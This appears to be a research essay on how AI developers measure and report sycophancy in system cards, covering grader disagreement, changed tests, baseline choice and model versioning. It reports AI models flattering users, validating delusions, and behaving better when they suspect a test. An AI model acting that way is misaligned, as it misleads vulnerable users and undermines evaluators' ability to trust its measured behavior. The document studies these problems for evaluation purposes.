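Much of the disagreement between graders comes from how they define sycophancy. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, follows the ELEPHANT framework and measures one kind of sycophancy by telling the judge to output 1 if the response is emotionally validating and 0 if it isn't. "That sounds painful, but you owe her an apology" would probably get a 1. The judge in *SyPS* checks for uncritical endorsement of the user's framing and probably wouldn't count the same sentence as sycophantic. Neither definition is absurd, but a developer who switched from the first to the second could report a large drop in sycophancy even if its model hadn't changed.

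Judges can misapply a sensible definition if it is poorly worded. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adapts ELEPHANT's instructions because judges sometimes counted sympathy for another person in the story as sympathy for the user. The revised instructions state that the user is the person asking for advice.

Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON Bench's grading rules to 55 conversations in which the user presents valid new evidence and the model should change its mind. The rules count any departure from the model's original position as a flip. Under them, 25 of the 55 conversations contained flips, so a model that ignored the evidence would have scored better.

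In a larger comparison, Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had a Gemini judge score 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models on separate five-point scales for sycophancy and refusal. A pass-or-fail verdict based on the refusal score explained only 29% of the variation in the sycophancy scores. A model can decline a request and still flatter the person who made it, so a high pass rate on a safety test is little evidence that the model isn't sycophantic. Keough also checked whether the judge favored its own generation of models and found that it scored them about 0.06 points more harshly, which is some reassurance about developers who grade with their own models. One limitation is that Keough did not log which model judged each response, a step Keough advises others to take.

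Identical instructions don't guarantee similar scores either, as the SycEval rerun showed. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek labeled 6.67% of one set of responses sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.30% of the same set sycophantic. They seem to have differed over non-committal responses, which could be called sycophantic for not refuting a false claim or acceptable for not endorsing it. GPT-4o-mini also made outright errors, sometimes labeling an answer both correct and an endorsement of the misconception. The Meta researchers found a smaller spread among three judges, which flagged 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of the same 28,402 responses.

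*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a paper on AI tutors, reports that most of the disagreement between graders is over responses that mix empathy, hedging, partial concession and correction. Developers are trying to teach models to disagree kindly, and as they succeed, more responses may be of the kind that graders judge least reliably.

Changing the grader affects models' scores more than their ranking. In *Pander Score* (2026), one judge scored every model 6 to 34 points higher than another judge did on one of the two measures, but the ranking stayed stable. So with a different grader, GPT-5 would probably still score as less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but the reduction might not be 64%. Even the ranking is less certain if OpenAI trained GPT-5 against the same grader that scored it.

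## Comparing figures across releases

If a developer ran the same sycophancy test on every model it released, an outsider could follow the score from card to card. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made this easy. OpenAI published a sycophancy score for GPT-5 in August 2025, but the follow-up cards examined here cover related behaviors instead. Anthropic has tested for sycophancy repeatedly, but with several different tests and an audit that keeps growing.

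### OpenAI's cards after GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was still developing benchmarks for conversations with users in distress. It published results from two new tests in October 2025, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. The emotional reliance test looks for responses that break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The mental health test looks for rule-breaking responses to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), both tests were part of the regular pre-release review. OpenAI doesn't mention sycophancy in either addendum.

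OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports on the same two behaviors in long conversations with a simulated user. OpenAI kept these tests in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), in *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to ChatGPT, and in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, also have a section on a benchmark called MentalHealthBench.

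| Date | OpenAI document | Separate sycophancy score | Tests of related behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2025 | GPT-5 card | Yes, offline and online | In development |
| Oct. 27, 2025 | Addendum on sensitive conversations | No | Emotional reliance, mental health |
| Nov. 12, 2025 | GPT-5.1 addendum | No | The same, offline and online |
| Mar. 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking card | None among the baseline safety tests | The same, with simulated users |
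| Apr. 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 card | None in the safety and health sections | The same, with simulated users |
| Aug. 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 August update | No section | The same, plus emotional reliance in users under 18 |
| Sept. 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra card | No section | The same as in August |
| Oct. 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna update | None in the safety and health sections | Simulated users, MentalHealthBench |
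| Oct. 26, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra addendum | None in the safety and health sections | Simulated users, MentalHealthBench |

Anyone extending the table to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, should search the card and not rely on reviews. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card at length and lists no section on sycophancy. But Mowshowitz deliberately skips results that look as expected, which would include an unremarkable sycophancy score. Searching for related words such as "flattery" and "validation" also helps, since a result can appear under another heading.

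The newer tests overlap with sycophancy but can't replace a test of it. A model that encourages a psychotic user's beliefs is being sycophantic, and it would fail the mental health test. A model that calls a hopeless business plan brilliant would probably pass both tests, because its praise involves neither psychosis nor emotional reliance. Conversely, a model could fail the emotional reliance test by presenting itself as a substitute for the user's friends, even if it disagreed with the user about everything else. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists emotional reliance, mental health emergencies and sycophancy separately, as three areas in which the company was working on improvements.

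In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was far less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But when OpenAI later ran the new tests on the August version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, only 27.3% of its responses passed on mental health and 50.7% on emotional reliance. OpenAI had deliberately made these tests hard, so the scores can't be compared with the sycophancy score. Still, anyone who had inferred from the sycophancy result that GPT-5 handled delusional users well would have been wrong.

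The scoring also differs. The newer tests measure the share of responses that don't break a rule, so each response either passes or fails. Mild flattery doesn't break a rule, so a model could become much more flattering without its score falling.

### OpenAI's warning about older scores

A test's results may not be comparable from one card to the next, even when the test keeps its name. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier cards that don't appear in the new table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" to the new results. OpenAI repeated the warning for GPT-6 Astra. In April, it had said only that an older model's values might vary slightly from those published at launch.

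The warning is about tests for disallowed content, but the same reasons apply to sycophancy scores, which depend at least as much on the grader. Some changes are easy to miss. The main measure for disallowed content previously covered only the model's output. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI renamed it "safe completion rate" and extended it to the model's actions.

For example, OpenAI reported GPT-5.4's results on HealthBench, a public test of 5,000 realistic health conversations, in March 2026. In April, it switched to an updated version of the test, rescored several older models and added a second score that penalizes long responses.

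| Model | March card | April card | April card, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | (not yet released) | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 points better than GPT-5.4 on the April version of the test. Comparing GPT-5.5's unadjusted 58.4 with GPT-5.4's March score of 62.6 would make the new model look 4.2 points worse.

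Subtracting a constant from the March scores wouldn't fix this, because GPT-5.2's score fell 2.6 points between the two cards and GPT-5.4's fell 6.9. Besides changing the scoring, OpenAI may have run GPT-5.4 with different settings or tested a later version of it, since its responses averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in April. Readers can see these differences only because OpenAI rescored the older models. If a developer changed its sycophancy test and published only the new model's score, readers could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

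### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's cards pose a different problem, because "sycophancy" can refer to several tests even within one document.

| Date | Model and test | What counts as sycophancy | Format and scale | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, test suite | Praising terrible ideas, inventing errors in correct code and similar failures | Single responses; failure rate | Earlier Claude models |
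| Nov. 2025 | Opus 4.5, audit | Unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas; delusions scored separately | Many turns; "rate or severity", lower is better | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 |
| Nov. 2025 | Opus 4.5, recovery test | Failing to correct course after earlier flattery | Continuation of a real conversation; pass rate, higher is better | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (in the December post) |
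| Nov. 2025 | Opus 4.5, prompt test | Includes weak pushback against users convinced of impossible scenarios | Simulated user prompts; higher is better | The same model with altered internal signals |
| 2026 | Mythos 5.1, audit | A six-word definition; one of several dozen scores | Many turns; average score | Other recent Claude models |

Three of the five rows come from the Opus 4.5 card. The audit scores delusions separately, but in the prompt test Anthropic counted a failure to push back against users with impossible beliefs as sycophancy. A low score is also good in the audit but bad in the prompt test, so someone who copied the numbers without these notes could easily record an improvement as a decline.

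The audit is the closest thing Anthropic has to a continuous series, but between Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic more than tripled the number of scenarios and replaced the judge. Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, falls in between, with about 1,150 scenarios according to a third-party summary, *Automated Behavioral Audit*. A larger audit should be better, but after these changes a score of, say, 1.5 in one card doesn't mean the same as 1.5 in another.

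Anthropic partly solves this by including older models in each comparison. It compared Opus 5's audit scores with those of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. That comparison is sound as long as Anthropic ran all four models through the same version of the audit, even if earlier versions differed. These overlaps also link one card to the next, because Opus 5 is a point of comparison for Mythos 5.1. But the links are only as useful as the detail Anthropic publishes for each behavior, and summaries of the audit usually cover the overall score. One commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, places Mythos 5.1 ahead of Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 overall and slightly behind Opus 5. Anthropic likewise describes a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior but reports less sycophancy in the same audit, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to sycophancy.

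Reductions from successive releases can be multiplied together only if they all come from the same test. Combining the 70% to 85% reduction for Opus 4.5 with the later halving for Opus 4.7 would suggest that sycophancy fell by 85% to 92.5% between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7. That result is meaningless because the first figure comes from the audit, the second comes from a stress test on relationship advice, and neither covers the change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

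### xAI and Google

xAI took a simpler approach in 2025. It used a public test, originally from Anthropic researchers, that measures whether a model gives a wrong answer because the user has suggested one. xAI reported a sycophancy rate of 0.07 for Grok 4 in August, and of 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of Grok 4.1 in November. Here a developer published a figure that had got worse. Because the test is public, outsiders can also try to reproduce it. Its weakness is that it covers only factual agreement.

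When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic but gave no figure in the announcement. A claim like that leaves little to check, because outsiders can test Gemini 3 and its predecessor but can't tell which behavior Google meant or how large an improvement it found.

### One word for several behaviors

Developers' definitions differ partly because sycophancy covers at least four behaviors:

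- agreeing with a user's factual mistake
- praising the user or their work more than it deserves
- taking the user's side in personal matters
- accepting a delusion

Factual agreement is by far the easiest to grade because there is an answer key. A developer that wants a stable number that is easy to produce will tend to choose the first, while one worried about vulnerable users will care most about the last.

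A model that does well on one test of sycophancy may do badly on another. The public benchmark syco-bench has four tests, and scores on them are only weakly correlated. The first measures whether a model favors the user's side when the user describes a dispute with a friend. The second measures how far a model's stated opinions move toward the user's. The third checks whether a model rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own, and the fourth checks whether it goes along with delusional statements.

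Weak correlations don't prove that the behaviors are separate, because scores from a short, noisy test will correlate weakly with everything, even a second run of the same test. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence by comparing a model's internal activity when it agreed with a user's false claim and when it praised the user. The two behaviors corresponded to different directions in that activity, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken one without much effect on the other. If training can also change them separately, a developer could remove most of a model's flattery while barely changing how readily it accepts false claims.

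This makes a change of definition more serious than a change of grader. A new grader usually leaves the ranking of models intact, but tests of different behaviors may rank them differently. For example, a new model might praise bad work half as often as the old one but accept users' delusions twice as often. A developer that tested for flattery last year and for acceptance of delusions this year would report two true results, but readers couldn't learn of the trade-off from either one.

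A single combined score doesn't solve the problem, because it depends on how much weight each behavior gets. If flattery falls from 20% to 10% while acceptance of delusions rises from 5% to 10%, the simple average falls from 12.5% to 10%, even though many people would consider the new model worse. Reporting the four behaviors separately is more useful, and Anthropic partly does this by giving delusions their own score.

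### Good reasons to change a test

Developers may still have good reason to replace a test. The most common reason is saturation, which means that models do so well on a test that the scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI gives this as its reason for moving to harder tests of disallowed content.

As sycophantic responses become rarer, a test needs more prompts to detect a further halving of the rate. If an old model gives sycophantic responses to 4% of the prompts and a new one to 2%, a test needs roughly 560 prompts for that difference to be statistically significant. If the rates are 0.5% and 0.25%, it needs about 4,600. By August 2025, gpt-5-thinking's score on OpenAI's sycophancy test was already down to 0.040, so OpenAI may have had little more to learn from that test.

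A test can also saturate because developers train on similar material. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI acknowledged that both of its tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) came from the same data as its training examples. The tests therefore couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks. By September, OpenAI had retired them as saturated. It was right to do so, because keeping them for the sake of an unbroken series would have produced near-perfect scores that were little evidence of safety.

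Other tests turn out to be faulty. OpenAI dropped two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's written reasoning, after finding that their graders seemed to produce misleading results. It explained the problem in the card and said that the tests would return once it had fixed them. This is a good way to retire a sycophancy test. If OpenAI had included a sentence on why the GPT-5 score had no successor, readers would have known whether the test was saturated, flawed or no longer a priority.

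Developers also change their tests as they come to understand a behavior better. OpenAI's first tests of emotional reliance scored only the last response in a fixed conversation. The later ones score every response in a conversation that develops with a simulated user, which can expose problems that appear only after many turns. After what happened with GPT-4o, it would be strange to want OpenAI to keep testing single responses just to keep its figures comparable.

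Scores on an unchanged test can stop being comparable across releases, because a newer model may be better at recognizing that it is being tested and may behave better for that reason. Anthropic checked for this in Opus 4.5 by suppressing internal signals associated with the suspicion of being tested and running the sycophancy prompts again. With several of the signals suppressed, the model pushed back less clearly and forcefully. But suppressing random signals sometimes changed the scores by a similar amount, so Anthropic concluded that the effect was unlikely to be severe.

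That was a 2025 model, and OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and argues that if a new model's alignment scores are only similar to its predecessor's, that is a sign that alignment has worsened. This may be too pessimistic about sycophancy, since an ordinary request for feedback on a poem looks much less like a test than a staged chance to commit sabotage does. His argument is still a reason not to assume that an unchanged test measures sycophancy equally well in every release.

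### Bridging an old test and a new one

A developer can change its test without losing the comparison by running both tests on both models. Suppose it has an old test and a harder new one, and gets these rates of sycophantic responses:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 36% |
| New model | 10% | 27% |

If the developer had published only the old model's result on the old test and the new model's result on the new test, sycophancy would appear to have risen from 20% to 27%. With all four results, readers can see that it fell by 50% on the old test and 25% on the new one. Comparing the two tests also shows that the improvement was smaller on harder material.

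The four numbers can't be used to convert scores from one test to the other, because the old model's rate was 1.8 times as high on the new test, while the new model's was 2.7 times as high. HealthBench showed similar unevenness. A developer would have to run both tests on several more models to find out whether they at least rank models in the same order. If the old test measured flattery and the new one measures acceptance of delusions, testing more models won't make the scores convertible, and the developer should report two series under two names.

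OpenAI has already done some of this. For the October 2025 addendum, it ran its new tests on both the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant, which filled in the right-hand column of the table. To fill in the left-hand column, OpenAI would have had to rerun the sycophancy test from the GPT-5 card on the October model. Readers would then know whether the large improvement on emotional reliance, from 50.7% to 97.6%, came with any change in sycophancy.

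The HealthBench results in the GPT-5.5 card are more complete. OpenAI published adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side for five models. GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score, 64.2, but the lowest adjusted score, 50.9, because its responses were so long. Readers can see that the new scoring rule caused the drop. The same layout would suit a sycophancy test whose scoring had changed, for example because the grader no longer rewarded models for adding many caveats.

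OpenAI also has a way to check whether a new method is biased. For the GPT-5.5 card, it took anonymized conversations between users and GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write a new last response for each, and estimated how often these responses would break its rules. When it did the same with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the rates sometimes differed from those in the model's actual conversations. Since the model was the same, the difference had to come from the method, and OpenAI warned readers about it. The company used this approach for disallowed content and deception, and it would work just as well for sycophancy.

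The choice of prompts can still bias a comparison, even when both models take the same test. OpenAI builds many of its harder tests around cases that its existing models handle badly. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it puts the old model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each flatter the user on 10 out of 100 prompts, with only 3 prompts in common. If the developer makes a new test from the old model's 10 failures, the old model will fail all 10 and the new one only 3. The test would show a 70% reduction even though the two models are equally sycophantic.

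OpenAI describes a case of this in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it had selected prompts designed to get past the safeguards of earlier models and notes that those models' lower scores were to be expected. The effect may also have contributed to OpenAI's October 2025 results. Failures fell by 90% on the mental health test and 95% on the emotional reliance test, whereas OpenAI put the general reduction in unsatisfactory responses at 65% to 80%. A fair comparison of two models needs prompts that the developer chose without looking at how either model responded.

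The extra work is small for a developer, which already has both models and both tests. If running everything twice is too much, it can include a few hundred old prompts in the new test and report the results on them separately, as exam boards reuse some questions to compare one year's candidates with the next. In either case it has to keep the old grader, including the exact model that did the grading, because the old prompts with a new grader are in effect a new test.

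## Checking the baseline

If a developer's new model gives sycophantic responses to 10% of test prompts, and its two older models did so for 20% and 5%, the developer can truthfully report that the rate has halved or doubled, depending on which older model it uses as the baseline. To check a baseline, an outsider has to ask which other models the developer could have used and how the reported change would have differed.

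### The missing o3 figure

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI says it compares each new model with its predecessor. For gpt-5-main that is GPT-4o, and for gpt-5-thinking it is o3, an earlier reasoning model. OpenAI does this in its tests for hallucination, deception and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). On one coding test, for example, the deception rate fell from 0.47 for o3 to 0.17 for gpt-5-thinking. But the only baseline in the sycophancy table is GPT-4o, so the 72% reduction for gpt-5-thinking isn't measured against its predecessor, o3.

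gpt-5-thinking is newer than GPT-4o and also reasons before it answers. A score for o3 would have helped to separate the two effects. If o3 had scored 0.12, most of the gain would have come with the new generation. If it had scored 0.04, the older reasoning model was already just as good, and people who used o3 every day gained nothing by switching. At 0.03, the new model would have been a third worse than its predecessor.

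Some outside evidence suggests that o3 was already good at avoiding sycophancy. Spiral-Bench, a test by the researcher Sam Paech, puts models through 30 simulated conversations with a suggestible user who drifts toward conspiracy theories or manic ideas. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 for safety and o3 scored above 86. GPT-4o stood out for telling users things like "You're not crazy." These scores are only a hint about sycophancy, because they also count behavior such as recommending professional help, and GPT-5 judged its own conversations.

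OpenAI had good reasons to include GPT-4o, but they don't justify leaving out o3. GPT-4o was the model with the sycophancy problem in April, and because GPT-5 automatically sends some questions to gpt-5-thinking, people used to GPT-4o would now get answers from both new models. In its November card, OpenAI did compare two reasoning models. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored higher than gpt-5-thinking on mental health (0.684 against 0.466) and slightly lower on emotional reliance (0.785 against 0.812).

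### One baseline for three Claude models

Anthropic reported that sycophancy had fallen by 70% to 85% in its three 4.5 models, but it compared all three with Opus 4.1, which is the predecessor of Opus 4.5 only. People who switched to Sonnet 4.5 had more likely been using Sonnet 4, and the previous Haiku was Haiku 3.5.

A common baseline does let readers compare the three new models with each other. Opus 4.1 had also been Anthropic's frontier model. Whether that makes it a demanding standard for a small, cheap model like Haiku depends on how sycophancy varies with model size, and the evidence is mixed. Perez and colleagues found that larger models repeated users' views more often, but *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent pattern across the Llama and Mistral families.

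In October 2025, Anthropic had published a more useful chart, made with Petri, the public version of its audit tool. It gives the actual scores of five Claude models, so readers can choose which ones to compare. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.007 on sycophancy and Opus 3 about 0.037, a reduction of 81%. Opus 3 was the worst of the five, so any other baseline from the chart would give a smaller reduction. Against a model that scored 0.014, for example, the reduction would be 50%.

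The December post gives no older baseline for one of its sycophancy results. In its recovery test on suicide and self-harm, Anthropic included Opus 4.1, which scored 36% against 91% for Opus 4.5. In the sycophancy version, it gave scores only for the three new models. Opus 4.5 scored 10%, where higher is better, but readers can't tell whether that was an improvement on earlier models.

Anthropic has used closer comparisons elsewhere. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* compares Haiku's overall alignment with that of its predecessor as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. More recently, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reported that Sonnet 5.5 "stuck to what it believed" more often than Opus 5.5 but less often than Sonnet 5. Whether someone switching to Sonnet 5.5 would see an improvement or a decline on this measure therefore depends on which of the two models they used before.

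### When the sign changes

OpenAI's cards contain clearer cases of this. The metrics below are related to sycophancy but do not measure it. Each is the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's rules, so higher is better.

| Measure | Older baseline | Newer baseline | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 (GPT-5 Instant, August 2025) | 0.986 (GPT-5 Instant, October 2025) | 0.945 (GPT-5.1 Instant) |
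| Mental health | 0.251 (same) | 0.944 (same) | 0.883 (same) |
| Simulated self-harm conversations | 0.839 (GPT-5.5 Instant at launch) | 0.967 (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 0.901 (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |

GPT-5.1 Instant broke the rules on emotional reliance in 5.5% of its responses, which is 82% less often than the August model and almost four times as often as the October one. Both earlier models were called GPT-5 Instant, so "better than GPT-5" would have been true only in comparison with the August version. OpenAI published both scores and called the result a slight regression from October. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a commentary on the release, points out that the change from August to October was much bigger than the one from October to GPT-5.1.

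The self-harm result also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9.9% of the time, down from 16.1% for GPT-5.5 Instant at launch but three times the 3.3% of the June version. OpenAI used the June version as its main comparison because that was what ChatGPT users had been getting, and it reported a statistically significant regression, though it said it had seen no such increase in its online experiments. If OpenAI had left out the June figures, the result would have looked like an improvement.

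The baseline can also vary within a card. In the health section of the same card, OpenAI reports a gain of 15.6 points on HealthBench Professional, a test of work done by clinicians. The older model is labeled only "GPT-5.5 Instant", the launch version's label in the safety tables. If it is the launch version, some of that gain may have reached users by June.

### Choosing among older models

Developers usually choose the immediate predecessor as the baseline. This makes sense because users are moving from that model and want to know whether the new one will flatter them more. OpenAI also says that comparing each model with the last helps it track safety progress.

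The right baseline isn't always obvious. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, but it was also an update to the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed in use in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's safety tables include GPT-5.5 Instant but not the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Using a model's predecessor as the baseline can also hide a lack of progress. If a developer's releases alternate between sycophancy rates of 10% and 20%, it can announce a 50% reduction every second time without ever getting below 10%. Gradual increases are just as easy to miss. If the rate rises by one percentage point in each of five releases, from 5% to 10%, on a test with 1,000 prompts, no single increase would be statistically significant. Each model's card could fairly describe it as comparable to the last, even though the rate would have doubled over the five releases.

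Comparing each release with the best earlier model would expose both problems. This is the strictest of these baselines and the right one for a claim that a model is the least sycophantic yet. But it can be too strict, because the best score is partly luck. If five earlier models all have a true sycophancy rate of 10% and each answers 200 prompts, the best of them will typically score around 7.5% by chance. A new model with the same true rate would then appear about a third worse. A developer can avoid this by picking the best earlier model on one set of prompts and comparing it with the new model on another. The lowest score may also come from an overcorrected model, which would be a poor target.

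The third option is to keep one old model as a fixed reference for several years. Readers can then see small declines add up and compare successive releases with each other. But the comparison becomes less informative as models improve. If the old model flattered users 20% of the time, halving the rate from 1% to 0.5% only changes the reported reduction from 95% to 97.5%. The old model also has to remain available.

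### Human answers as a baseline

Comparing models with each other can't show whether the remaining sycophancy is high. It helps to know how people answer the same questions, which Cheng and colleagues measured with the ELEPHANT benchmark.

ELEPHANT compares models' answers with human answers to 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts, and the top-voted comment served as the human answer. GPT-4o graded the human and model answers on whether they validated the user's feelings, gave suggestions instead of clear guidance, and accepted the user's framing of the problem. A model's score is its rate of these behaviors minus the human rate. The 11 models tested had an average score of 45 percentage points.

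| Share of answers that... | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| validate the user (advice requests) | 22% | 78% | 66% |
| accept the user's framing (advice requests) | 60% | 94% | 82% |
| validate the user (poster in the wrong) | 7% | 83% | 52% |
| accept the user's framing (poster in the wrong) | 47% | 81% | 88% |
| validate the user (poster in the right) | 25% | 90% | 54% |

On advice requests, GPT-5 validated users 15% less often than GPT-4o did, though still three times as often as people did. But it accepted the framing of posters who were in the wrong more often than GPT-4o did. These results don't contradict the much larger reduction OpenAI reported, because the tests measure different things. The study used the November 2024 release of GPT-4o, which came months before the notorious update. Even that version scored above the average of the 11 models on all three measures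 for advice requests, so part of any successor's improvement could come from just being typical.

The last row may be the most informative. People validated posters in the right about three and a half times as often as those in the wrong, while GPT-5 validated both groups at nearly the same rate, 54% and 52%. This problem would be hard to notice by comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, which had it too.

There are good reasons not to treat the human rate as a target. Reddit commenters are blunt strangers, and Cheng and colleagues note that the commenters' judgments reflect Western and especially American norms. The researchers also leave open how a model ought to behave. For the posters in the wrong, the human rate was almost certain to be low, because the researchers selected posts that people had condemned. But the advice requests weren't selected this way, and the gap in validation there was just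 as wide. Length may explain some of that gap, since a long chatbot answer has more room for a sympathetic sentence than a short comment.

To avoid the question of norms, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 1,591 other conflicts from the opposing party's point of view, then asked each model for a verdict on both versions. Whatever one's values, it makes little sense to tell both sides of such a conflict that they did nothing wrong, so the natural baseline is zero. GPT-4o told both sides this in 40% of the pairs and GPT-5 in 22%. The test requires no human answers and no grader.

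When there are no human answers to compare against, someone has to choose a baseline. For a set of statements containing doubtful assumptions, Cheng and colleagues used 50%, the rate expected if a coin toss decided whether to accept each assumption. GPT-4o accepted 84% and GPT-5 accepted 95%. GPT-5's excess over the 50% baseline is about a third larger than GPT-4o's (45 points against 34), but its overall acceptance rate is only 13% higher. The researchers report both versions and leave the choice to the reader.

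One practical advantage of human answers is that no company can withdraw them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) draws 1,000 posts from the same set, in which the posters were in the wrong, and anyone could compare the models it tests with the same human comments. But Reddit is a common source of training data, so newer models may have seen the verdicts.

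### Reporting several baselines at once

Each of these baselines answers a different question, and a developer can report all of them in one small table. A workable rule would be:

1. Choose the baselines before running the test.
2. Include the version that most users had on the day before launch, the best earlier model, one old model that stays the same from card to card, and human answers if the test allows it.
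3. Score everything on the same prompts with the same grader, and print the actual scores.
4. Lead with the predecessor, and mention in the same sentence any baseline that reverses the result.

The third point matters because a baseline's score can change from one card to the next, as it did on HealthBench. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in OpenAI's October card but 0.688 in the November one, perhaps because OpenAI had revised the test. Someone who took the baseline from the October card would calculate that GPT-5.1 Instant had cut failures by 89% instead of 82%.

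OpenAI could make the fourth point for GPT-5.1 Instant in one sentence: "Failures on emotional reliance have risen from 1.4% to 5.5% since October but remain well below August's 31.2%." To write a similar sentence for gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI would first have needed to add o3's score to the sycophancy table.

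## Establishing which model is being tested

A name like GPT-4o can refer to several models in succession. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, Wu (2026) calculates that the model was available in ChatGPT for 641 days. OpenAI announced six general updates to it in that time. To check a published figure, outsiders have to find out which version the developer scored and whether they can still test it.

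### Snapshots, moving endpoints and products

A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, is one version of a model with fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training). A moving endpoint, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, is a name that the developer redirects to newer versions. Names without a date are easy to misread. In early 2025, the name gpt-4o in OpenAI's API still led to a snapshot from August 2024, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. Anyone who called gpt-4o then to study ChatGPT's behavior was testing an older model.

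ChatGPT itself is a product built around a model, and OpenAI can change how it behaves without touching the weights. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Wu's history of GPT-4o include several examples:

- **System prompt.** In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by rewriting its default personality instructions.
- **Routing.** From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. A tester who selected GPT-4o and described a painful breakup may have ended up grading a different model.
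- **Usage limits.** From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini instead, which could easily happen halfway through a long test.
- **Thinking time.** On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the Extended thinking setting for GPT-5.2. It restored the setting on February 4 and described the mistake in an entry of that date.

Two people can type the same prompt into ChatGPT on the same day and get different answers because ChatGPT has stored different information about them, or because one of them is in an A/B test.

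These layers can make a large difference. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through two endpoints meant for evaluating ChatGPT's models, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest. In each of the four conditions, they ran 14 conversations of 20 turns, with another model playing a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the responses for sycophancy and seven other behaviors.

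GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) through the API as it did in ChatGPT. GPT-5 showed less through the API than in ChatGPT, though the difference was smaller. As a result, GPT-5 scored about 67% lower than GPT-4o for negative behavior in ChatGPT, but more than 80% lower through the API. These figures are rough because there were so few conversations, but someone who tested only through the API would have overestimated the improvement for ChatGPT users.

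Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so memory is unlikely to explain the gap. They assumed that the underlying models were identical, which outsiders can't confirm. A tester can at least isolate the effect of the system prompt. *Syco-bench*, for example, reports results with and without the prompt from each provider's web interface.

### The history of chatgpt-4o-latest

OpenAI's *Changelog* for the API has only one entry about chatgpt-4o-latest, which records its launch in August 2024 as a "dynamic model" that would point to the latest GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The rest of the endpoint's history has to come from the notes for ChatGPT and from outsiders.

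| Date | Event | What OpenAI announced about the API |
|---|---|---|
| Aug. 15, 2024 | OpenAI launches the endpoint | Changelog entry |
| Sept. 3, 2024 | GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | Nothing about the endpoint |
| Nov. 20, 2024 | GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | A dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| Jan. 29, 2025 | GPT-4o update in ChatGPT | Nothing about the endpoint |
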